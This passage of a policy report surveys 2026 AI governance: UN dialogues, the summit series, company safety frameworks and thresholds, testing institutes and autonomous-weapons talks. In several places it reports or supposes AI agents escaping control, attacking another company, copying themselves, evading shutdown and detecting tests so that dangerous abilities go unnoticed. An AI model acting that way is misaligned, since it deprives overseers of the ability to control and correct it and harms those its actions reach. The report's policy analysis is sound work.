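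Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the two co-chairs, had hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He was presumably referring to the signing of the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. The meeting produced only a summary by the co-chairs, which does not commit any government.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. CADE, which follows digital policy, also lists human rights and child protection among the recurring themes.

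AI incidents are not on CADE's list, and no reporting system or emergency procedure is known to have come out of Geneva. This is unsurprising, because emergencies were not among the seven subjects the Assembly had given the Dialogue. The closest subjects were human oversight and safe and trustworthy AI. A smaller group of governments had taken up incident sharing at that summer's G7 summit in France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

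The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the delegates finished. The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so governments will have waited almost ten months before they can discuss the attack there. The founding resolution provides for one meeting a year and has no procedure for calling an extra one. In an emergency, governments would have to use the Security Council or a special session of the Assembly instead.

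### What the speech count shows

World leaders talk about AI far more than they used to. In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres recalled that only two other leaders mentioned AI when he raised it in his first speech to the Assembly's general debate in 2017. Five delegations raised it in 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. In September 2026, 128 speeches mentioned it, about two-thirds of the total.

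The count of 128 speakers measures attention to AI, whether a speaker wanted AI tutors for village schools or a treaty on escaped agents. The Center on International Cooperation cites the UN's observation that control, accountability and fair access were prominent concerns, so many speakers were evidently worried. But none of the 128 is known to have followed up with a formal request for an emergency session.

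Between 2022 and 2026 the Assembly acted on civilian AI by adopting the two resolutions of 2024 and the Compact, creating the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and appointing the Panel's members. These steps gave governments a common source of evidence and a regular place to meet, but they did not require developers to report incidents or governments to warn their neighbours.

### The arguments over a universal forum

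Kratsios argues for leaving regulation to elected representatives partly because of accountability, since voters cannot remove a UN co-chair. Speed is another argument for national action. The US government issued its June order against Anthropic within three days, while the Assembly took 11 months to agree on how a panel without powers should work.

China has argued for a forum in which every country has a say. Its 2024 resolution focused on what developing countries lack. China also has its own reasons to favour the Assembly. It can expect developing countries to give it more support there than it would get in a small group of rich democracies, and American export controls give it an interest in opposing technological barriers.

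Developing countries want results from the talks on AI as well as a place in them. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that governments had to fund their promises on AI and make measurable progress on them (South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). This matters in emergencies because a health ministry that employs nobody who understands AI agents cannot do much with a warning about one. Such expertise takes years to build, so it would have to be in place before the emergency.

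Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that no country, company or field of research could see the full picture alone. In November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, he called for common standards, shared methods of assessing risk, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. He wanted AI companies to be held responsible for their products, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue these proposals.

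The American objection applies more clearly to Guterres's framework than to the existing bodies, which cannot regulate anyone. The US government seems to fear what those bodies might become. But its alternative, that each country regulate its own companies, leaves a gap for countries without leading developers, such as Kenya in the hospital case. The Panel publishes its assessments to all member states at the same time, so Kenya would at least receive them as soon as the United States did.

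A universal arrangement for sharing warnings would not require the global control that the United States rejects. Governments will have a chance to discuss one in 2027. The Dialogue's next co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide in that session whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

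## What the Bletchley, Seoul and later AI summits agreed and what followed

Outside the UN, governments have discussed AI at a series of summits that Britain started in November 2023. The series has no charter or permanent staff. Each host chooses the guests and the agenda, and participants' promises are voluntary. But the first two summits led AI companies to promise to stop work on models that become too dangerous, and led governments to set up a network of testing bodies and a regular scientific report. All of these could help in an emergency, and the events of 2026 tested them.

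### Four summits and a fifth to come

| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | Who stayed out | Main promises by governments | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No participant | Build a shared understanding of frontier risks | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Propose thresholds for severe risks; link the safety institutes | Paris summit, for the thresholds |
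| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India | US, UK | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | None for safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary projects on access to AI and shared tools | None for safety |
| Geneva, 2027 | Not yet held | | | |

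Governments at Bletchley Park warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories said that many AI risks were international by nature and resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on them through existing forums, but did not say what would count as a reason to act.

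On the second day, a smaller group met without China, made up of the leaders of ten countries and the EU and the main Western AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments expected to have frontier models tested before and after release, and planned to share the results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be used. This was close to a promise to warn each other, but it covered test results rather than incidents.

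The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Ministers from a larger group signed a second, more detailed statement the next day. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces both texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

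France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers in Paris stressed AI's benefits over its risks, which left the future of the goals set in Seoul in doubt.

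India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration in the same week that Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was not binding. The projects attached to the declaration included a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, which might help countries with few experts of their own. Several AI companies also promised to publish statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages, but none of these projects or promises concerned emergencies.

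### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Four more joined later. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use. It also promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It had to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

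By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated). METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

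The published frameworks differ in how much a company must do when a model reaches the highest level of risk. Bengio and colleagues compared them as they stood in late 2025.

| Company | Highest level or threshold | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet the standard for that level |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
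| Naver | High risk | Not deploy the system |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | Not release the model publicly without appropriate safeguards |
| Microsoft | High or critical | Carry out further review and add safeguards |
| NVIDIA | Fifth of five levels | Have an independent committee, such as its own ethics committee, approve a detailed risk assessment |

METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Only six companies included both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So fewer than a third of the signatories had published a policy covering both parts of the Seoul promise.

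It is also hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the team allowed that this may be natural in a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would decide or check afterwards whether it had complied. A study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept an earlier round of voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights.

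The Seoul commitments would have been of limited use to Australia even if every company had kept them. The signatories agreed to "work toward information sharing" and to give trusted parties, such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. They defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI has its headquarters in the United States, so it did not break its Seoul commitments by waiting 83 days to tell the Australian government.

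Some of what the companies promised at Seoul has since become law. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and can penalize those that ignore their own, which the Seoul text did not provide for. The EU's code of practice calls for similar documents, and its signatories include Mistral and IBM.

### How the promise held in 2026

Anthropic had been the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026, three days after governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.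 METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions since then.

Whether this broke the Seoul commitment depends on a clause near the start of the text. The paragraph on not developing or deploying a model, the fourth of eight, makes no exception for competition. But under the earlier clause, the companies' "approaches", as set out in all eight paragraphs, may evolve if the companies explain the change publicly. Read literally, that clause lets a company drop the promise to stop and still comply.

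Anthropic argues, as others in this field have, that if the more careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. Mengesha noted that Anthropic had already said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without such safeguards, which he described as a relaxation of its commitments.

But the Seoul commitments were supposed to deal with this problem. It is easier for a company to stop if it expects its rivals to stop at the same point, which is why it helps if twenty of them make the promise together. The joint promise adds very little if each company reserves the right to continue when the others do. And a company will rarely be sure that it has a significant lead.

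Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August, six months after dropping the pledge. This shows that a company may pause without having promised to, though Anthropic chose what to pause and for how long.

OpenAI faced the more direct test. Its framework defines a Critical capability as one that presents "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm". A model at this level needs strong safeguards even during development. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that statement and that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began releasing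 the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to have the full capabilities.

The process worked on paper, in that OpenAI had a threshold, noticed that a model might have crossed it, restricted its own work and added safeguards before the release. The Seoul text rules out a release only if safeguards cannot bring the risk down, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards had done so. But no outside body had to agree with that judgement, and OpenAI, which earns money from the release, also set the threshold and measured the model itself. The escape during training on 20 September suggests that the company's controls on development still had gaps, although OpenAI has not said that the agent was running on Astra.

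Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend coordinated verification, so that outsiders can check safety commitments, compare them between companies and track them over time. For Astra, that might have meant a second evaluator confirming the safeguards before release. Britain's institute tested the model beforehand but had no power to delay its release.

### The thresholds that governments did not set

The ministers in Seoul made a similar promise. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and aimed to have proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

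The ministers' statement gives two examples of AI abilities that could pose severe risks. One is meaningful help for a non-state group trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is an AI system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. OpenAI's agents evaded oversight in some of these ways in 2026.

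No joint proposal is publicly known to have appeared before the Paris summit or since. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains any thresholds, and by early December 2026 they were almost 22 months late.

Companies set their own thresholds instead. Under the EU's code, a developer defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. California's law also lets developers define the thresholds and describe them in their frameworks. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the law. Bengio and colleagues write that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are common in aviation and nuclear power.

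Governments had good reasons to find this difficult. A threshold is only useful if somebody can measure whether a model has crossed it, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Any fixed limit may also become outdated within a year or so. And a country with leading developers has little to gain from letting others help decide when its companies' models are too dangerous.

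But without an agreed threshold, governments have to argue about how serious a risk is during the emergency itself. In the hospital case, Kenya had to argue at the Security Council that an agent nobody could switch off was a threat to the peace. If 27 governments, including Kenya and the United States, had already agreed that a model able to copy itself and evade shutdown posed a severe risk, the American delegate would have found it awkward to dispute the point. The agreement would not have obliged the United States to act, but it would have left the Council with one less thing to argue about in a meeting that had to be short.

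### The network of safety institutes

In Seoul, the leaders of the ten countries and the EU also said they wanted an international network to advance the science of AI safety. They listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps they might take. The network started work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

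This membership would suit the hospital case unusually well. Canada, Kenya and the developer's home country are all members, and the EU could represent Portugal. Only Brazil, where the agent's computers are, is missing. The people in the network also know how to test AI models, whereas diplomats in New York would first need someone to explain the agent to them.

The network's members have mainly worked together by testing the same models in several countries and comparing the methods. After a pilot at the launch, they published a second exercise in February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department lists every member of the network except the United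 States as a participant.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was on AI agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information among its subjects. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Specialists from these governments had therefore worked together on how to test agents' use of cyber tools a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

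In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as of name. Britain had already renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute had dropped the word "safety" from its name that June. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

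The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the standards agency it belongs to, said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and for rigorous measurement science. The narrower mandate may have helped keep the United States in a group that it might otherwise have left. A shared method for testing models is also valuable in itself, because without one, British and Japanese tests of the same agent could give results that aren't comparable.

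The latest known publication from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to good practice. It is dated July 2026, the month of the attack, but covers topics such as defining the aims of an evaluation and choosing suitable tests.

The members are not publicly known to have acted together after the attack. They issued no joint assessment of OpenAI's agents and announced no joint test of the models involved. Separately, Britain's institute published its findings on Astra, and Australia's took part in the review of the Medicare break-in. The institutes' staff know each other from the joint tests and may also have talked privately, but any such talks did not get word of the Medicare break-in to Australia sooner.

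The network could take on a role in the assessment step with few changes. Each institute could name a contact available at any hour, and the members could agree in advance how to divide urgent model testing. In the hospital case, they could run the developer's model in isolation and try to predict how the agent would spread. To get the model, they would need the developer's consent or an order from the American government. They would also need their own governments to return to monitoring incidents, as the leaders had suggested in Seoul.

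### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has lasted better than most of the other promises. UK Parliament records describe it as a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, the first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. China and Kenya nominated members, but the United States did not.

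The 2026 edition treats incident reporting as one of several ways for companies and governments to collect evidence about risks. Its chapter on preparedness assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures into four groups, according to whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards.

Their examples of each for cyberattacks would apply directly to the hospitals. Asking staff for a second proof of identity makes stolen passwords less useful. If a hospital has divided its network into separate parts, it can shut down the infected ones while backup systems keep essential services running. Technicians can restore the records from offline copies. Afterwards, a report to a qualified body can help other hospitals close the same gap. None of these measures requires knowing whose agent it is, so a hospital in Nairobi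 could take them without help from San Francisco or New York.

Preparation in one place may still fail because of a weakness elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital might restore its records but still have to postpone operations if the laboratory that tests its blood samples is offline.

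Bengio and colleagues found hardly any concrete evidence on whether such measures work against AI-related harm, and many of the measures are at an early stage. Funding is small compared with what companies spend on AI itself. Britain's institute offered grants worth up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger than the British grants, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers.

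The edition also concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which it defined as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. By that definition, the conclusion may still have been right in July, because OpenAI was able to contain its agents once it noticed them. But the edition's evidence dates from before December 2025, and within eight months agents had broken into another company without their developer's knowledge. An annual report can tell a government what to prepare for, but in a fast-moving emergency it would mostly serve as background reading. The report's team can work faster, as it did when it published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. In 2026, Bengio's detailed account of the attack came out through the UN's Scientific Panel.

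### Whether a summit could meet urgently

The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no procedure for calling an urgent meeting. The governments at Bletchley said only that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and those in Seoul said the same of the next summit in France. No such procedure is known to have been agreed in Paris or New Delhi. The summits have also become less frequent. Seoul followed Bletchley by less than seven months, while a year passed between Paris and New Delhi.

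Any government can call an extra summit without a vote or a finding of a threat to the peace, and no invited country can veto it. The Bletchley participants would be the right group for the hospital case, since they included Canada, Kenya, Brazil, China, the United States and the EU. A British or Swiss minister could probably get many of them onto a video call within a day.

It is unclear whether the last host, the next host or Britain, as the founder, decides whether to call an extraordinary summit between the regular ones, and none of them keeps an official list of whom to contact. No host or group of states is publicly known to have called one in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare disclosure. France, the host in 2025, used its presidency of the Security Council instead. Switzerland is not known to have considered bringing its summit forward.

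One reason may be that each government found another forum more useful. Australia wanted answers from OpenAI and could question the company in Sydney. The United States and China preferred to deal with each other directly. A hasty summit would also have been embarrassing if the United States had declined to come. These reasons are guesses, but they would also apply in the next emergency.

### From safety to investment?

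Critics say the summits began with safety and ended up promoting investment. The summits' names and announcements support this. "Safety" disappeared from the title after Bletchley. The best-remembered result of Paris was France's €109 billion investment announcement, and in New Delhi Indian ministers spoke of more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. The governments also appear to have missed their own deadline for risk thresholds, and the British and American institutes and the network itself dropped "safety" from their names.

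Defenders of the early summits can point to the testing institutes and company frameworks that came out of them. Before Bletchley, no government had an institute for testing frontier models, though Britain had set up a task force that grew into one. By 2026 the institutes' network had ten members comparing their methods, and governments turned to the institutes when they needed to understand what had gone wrong. Officials at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology still describe the network's purpose as rigorous, practical testing. The company frameworks began as voluntary documents that lawmakers in California and Brussels could later turn into rules.

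Both judgements are largely correct, because they concern different years. Nearly everything that was useful in 2026 goes back to Bletchley and Seoul, which were held within seven months of each other. The later summits did more to widen attendance than to add safeguards. Wider attendance has some value, since an agent can attack hospitals in countries that were not invited to Bletchley, and those countries are more likely to attend if the agenda includes their access to AI. But the summits' defenders may give them too much credit for the institutes, which depend on national budgets and laws, so Britain could keep testing models even if the summits stopped.

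The shift to investment probably did the most harm to the unfinished work on thresholds, which needed governments to keep negotiating after the Seoul summit. Switzerland could resume that work in Geneva. Negotiators there could test their definitions on the agents that escaped in 2026, whereas the ministers in Seoul had no real cases to use.

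## What has been agreed on military AI

Governments discuss military AI in talks about weapons and the law of war, and the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue do not cover it. Since 2014 these talks have produced a shared description of autonomous weapons and wide support for human control, but no treaty.

### Why the talks are separate

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a clear separation within the UN between work on military AI and work on civilian AI. The reasons are mostly historical. In 2014 governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so a weapon that chooses its own targets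 seemed to belong there. The UN set up its bodies on civilian AI 11 years later.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* gives this as the reason many major military states want the weapons talks to stay in the CCW instead of moving to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can outvote them.

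Some cases fall outside both tracks. The Panel could not examine the chatbot that reportedly misread a Chinese ship's cargo, and the weapons talks did not cover it because the chatbot could not fire weapons.

### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot chooses their targets. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

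Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has led the CCW's work on these weapons. In 2023 the parties asked it to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts discuss what the rules should contain before anyone decided whether they would be binding.

The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. For other weapons, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said armed forces should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to switch the weapon off in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

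The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to a meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The group campaigns for a treaty, but two diplomats also told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions.

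The experts provisionally agreed on which weapons they were discussing. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that a weapon is classified by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon fits the description if officers tell it to look for tanks and let it choose which ones to attack, but it may not if they pick out the particular enemy formation it attacks.

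### The review conference of November 2026

Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one close to that schedule. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

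In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority had backed, was weakened. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", and by that night an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

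The verb probably matters less than the reaction to it suggested. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later its work led to a binding treaty. Losing the commitment to a protocol with prohibitions was more serious.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the parties would have to agree to a treaty by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it again.

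### The General Assembly's votes

Other states have heavily outvoted the two governments in the General Assembly. All member states sit on the First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly.

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| AI in the military domain | Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
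| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The October 2026 text called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five opponents: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, which abstained, says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. A French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls this position calculated ambiguity.

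The United States changed its position the most. It supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2024 and opposed both a year later, after Trump had returned to office. The military AI resolution only encouraged cooperation and arranged three days of informal talks, but the US delegation objected that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

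Those talks took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. They covered military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, so their scope would include a chatbot that misreads intelligence. Most states wanted a permanent UN process on the subject. Russia attended and said it could accept one if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers.

### The summits on responsible military AI

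The Netherlands started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a voluntary text. Companies and researchers take part. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it.

The largest military powers, the United States and China, both endorsed the text in The Hague, but only the United States endorsed the one in Seoul, and neither endorsed the latest one, in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The text emphasised human control, clear military command and thorough risk assessment.

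According to BTW Media, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments support responsible use in principle but fear falling behind a rival that ignores the rules. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's written account of the meeting includes the statement, which was short and had no means of verification.

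A year later the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded that "human control and oversight" of these systems continue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they may have objected to other parts of the text, or to the Assembly instructing them at all, rather than to human control itself.

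The latest understanding is broader and less certain. On 20 November 2026, the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version might not cover a single drone strike, which the first would. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks recorded the agreement. Nobody outside the two governments can therefore tell which version Xi accepted.

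### When two armies misread each other

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Recent conflicts suggest what such a scenario might involve. Klare reported that, according to Pakistan's defence minister, one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another for the first time in May 2025. The following month, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked bases that housed Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack alone if it lost contact, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*.

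Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, Eastland and Westland, are fighting over a border. Westland sends 20 drones to destroy Eastland's air-defence radars. Its officers set the search area and the type of target, and each drone chooses its own radar. One drone mistakes an early-warning radar, which detects incoming nuclear missiles, for an air-defence radar and destroys it.

Eastland's analysis software treats the loss of that radar as the likely first step of a nuclear attack. The general on duty has ten minutes to decide what to do. He trusts the software and moves mobile missiles out of their base. Westland's software detects the movement and warns of a launch, so a general there now has ten minutes to decide as well.

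| Text | Would it apply? | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Yes, and it is binding | Probably little, since the radar was a military target |
| The experts' text of September 2026 | To the drones, but it is not binding | It calls for human judgement and control, which Westland would claim its officers had exercised |
| Assembly resolution on nuclear command | To both countries, as a recommendation | Nothing, because a human is making each decision |
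| Assembly resolution on military AI | Only in general terms | Nothing during the crisis, since it mainly arranged talks |
| A Coruña text | If they had endorsed it, and voluntarily | Better risk assessment beforehand, perhaps |
| US–China statements | Only if these were the United States and China | Nothing, because humans are involved |

The weapons talks are mainly about protecting civilians and soldiers under humanitarian law, whereas this mistake is dangerous because of what it makes the other side believe. Even the stronger rules that the ICRC (2026) proposes would not clearly forbid the strike. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as radars.

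Human control does not solve the problem either. Both generals are in charge, but neither has time to check the software's output. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

The most effective way for Westland to stop the escalation would be to phone Eastland and admit the mistake, but none of these texts requires it to do so. India and Pakistan stopped fighting on 10 May 2025 after their armies' heads of operations spoke by phone. The direct lines that Guterres called for in November could carry such a message.

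### Can consensus produce rules?

Critics of the CCW point to its record. Its previous review conference, in 2021, also ended without treaty talks, and a campaigner told Fortune (2021) that the result was "a complete failure". The convention gained its last new protocol in 2003. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to move towards negotiations. A year later, 70 of the 128 parties supported moving towards negotiations, but this did not change the result. Volpi Hiebert argues in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the leading military powers have lost interest in limits and that middle powers must press for responsible use.

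In den Bosch, who chaired the experts for three years, told delegates that they had found substantial common ground despite their differences. The positions of two governments that oppose a treaty support this. Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that human control is important for complying with it. Turkey rejects any step towards a binding treaty, yet it joined the consensus on a text that calls for human judgement and control.

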